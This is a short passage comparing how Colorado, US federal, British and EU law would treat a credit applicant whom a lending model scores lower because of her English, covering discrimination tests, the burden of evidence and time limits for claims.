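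The laws differ most if her income figure was right and the model scored her lower because of her English. Correcting her data wouldn't help, because none of it is wrong. Colorado's act has no discrimination test of its own, and under the CFPB's 2026 rule an ECOA claim would need proof of intent. In Britain she could sue for indirect race discrimination, which covers national origin, and the lender would have to justify penalising a writing style that doesn't predict repayment. EU law has a similar test for race and ethnic origin. She would still need evidence that the model disadvantages people like her, and the lender holds nearly all of it. In Britain she would normally have six months to bring the claim, compared with five years under ECOA.
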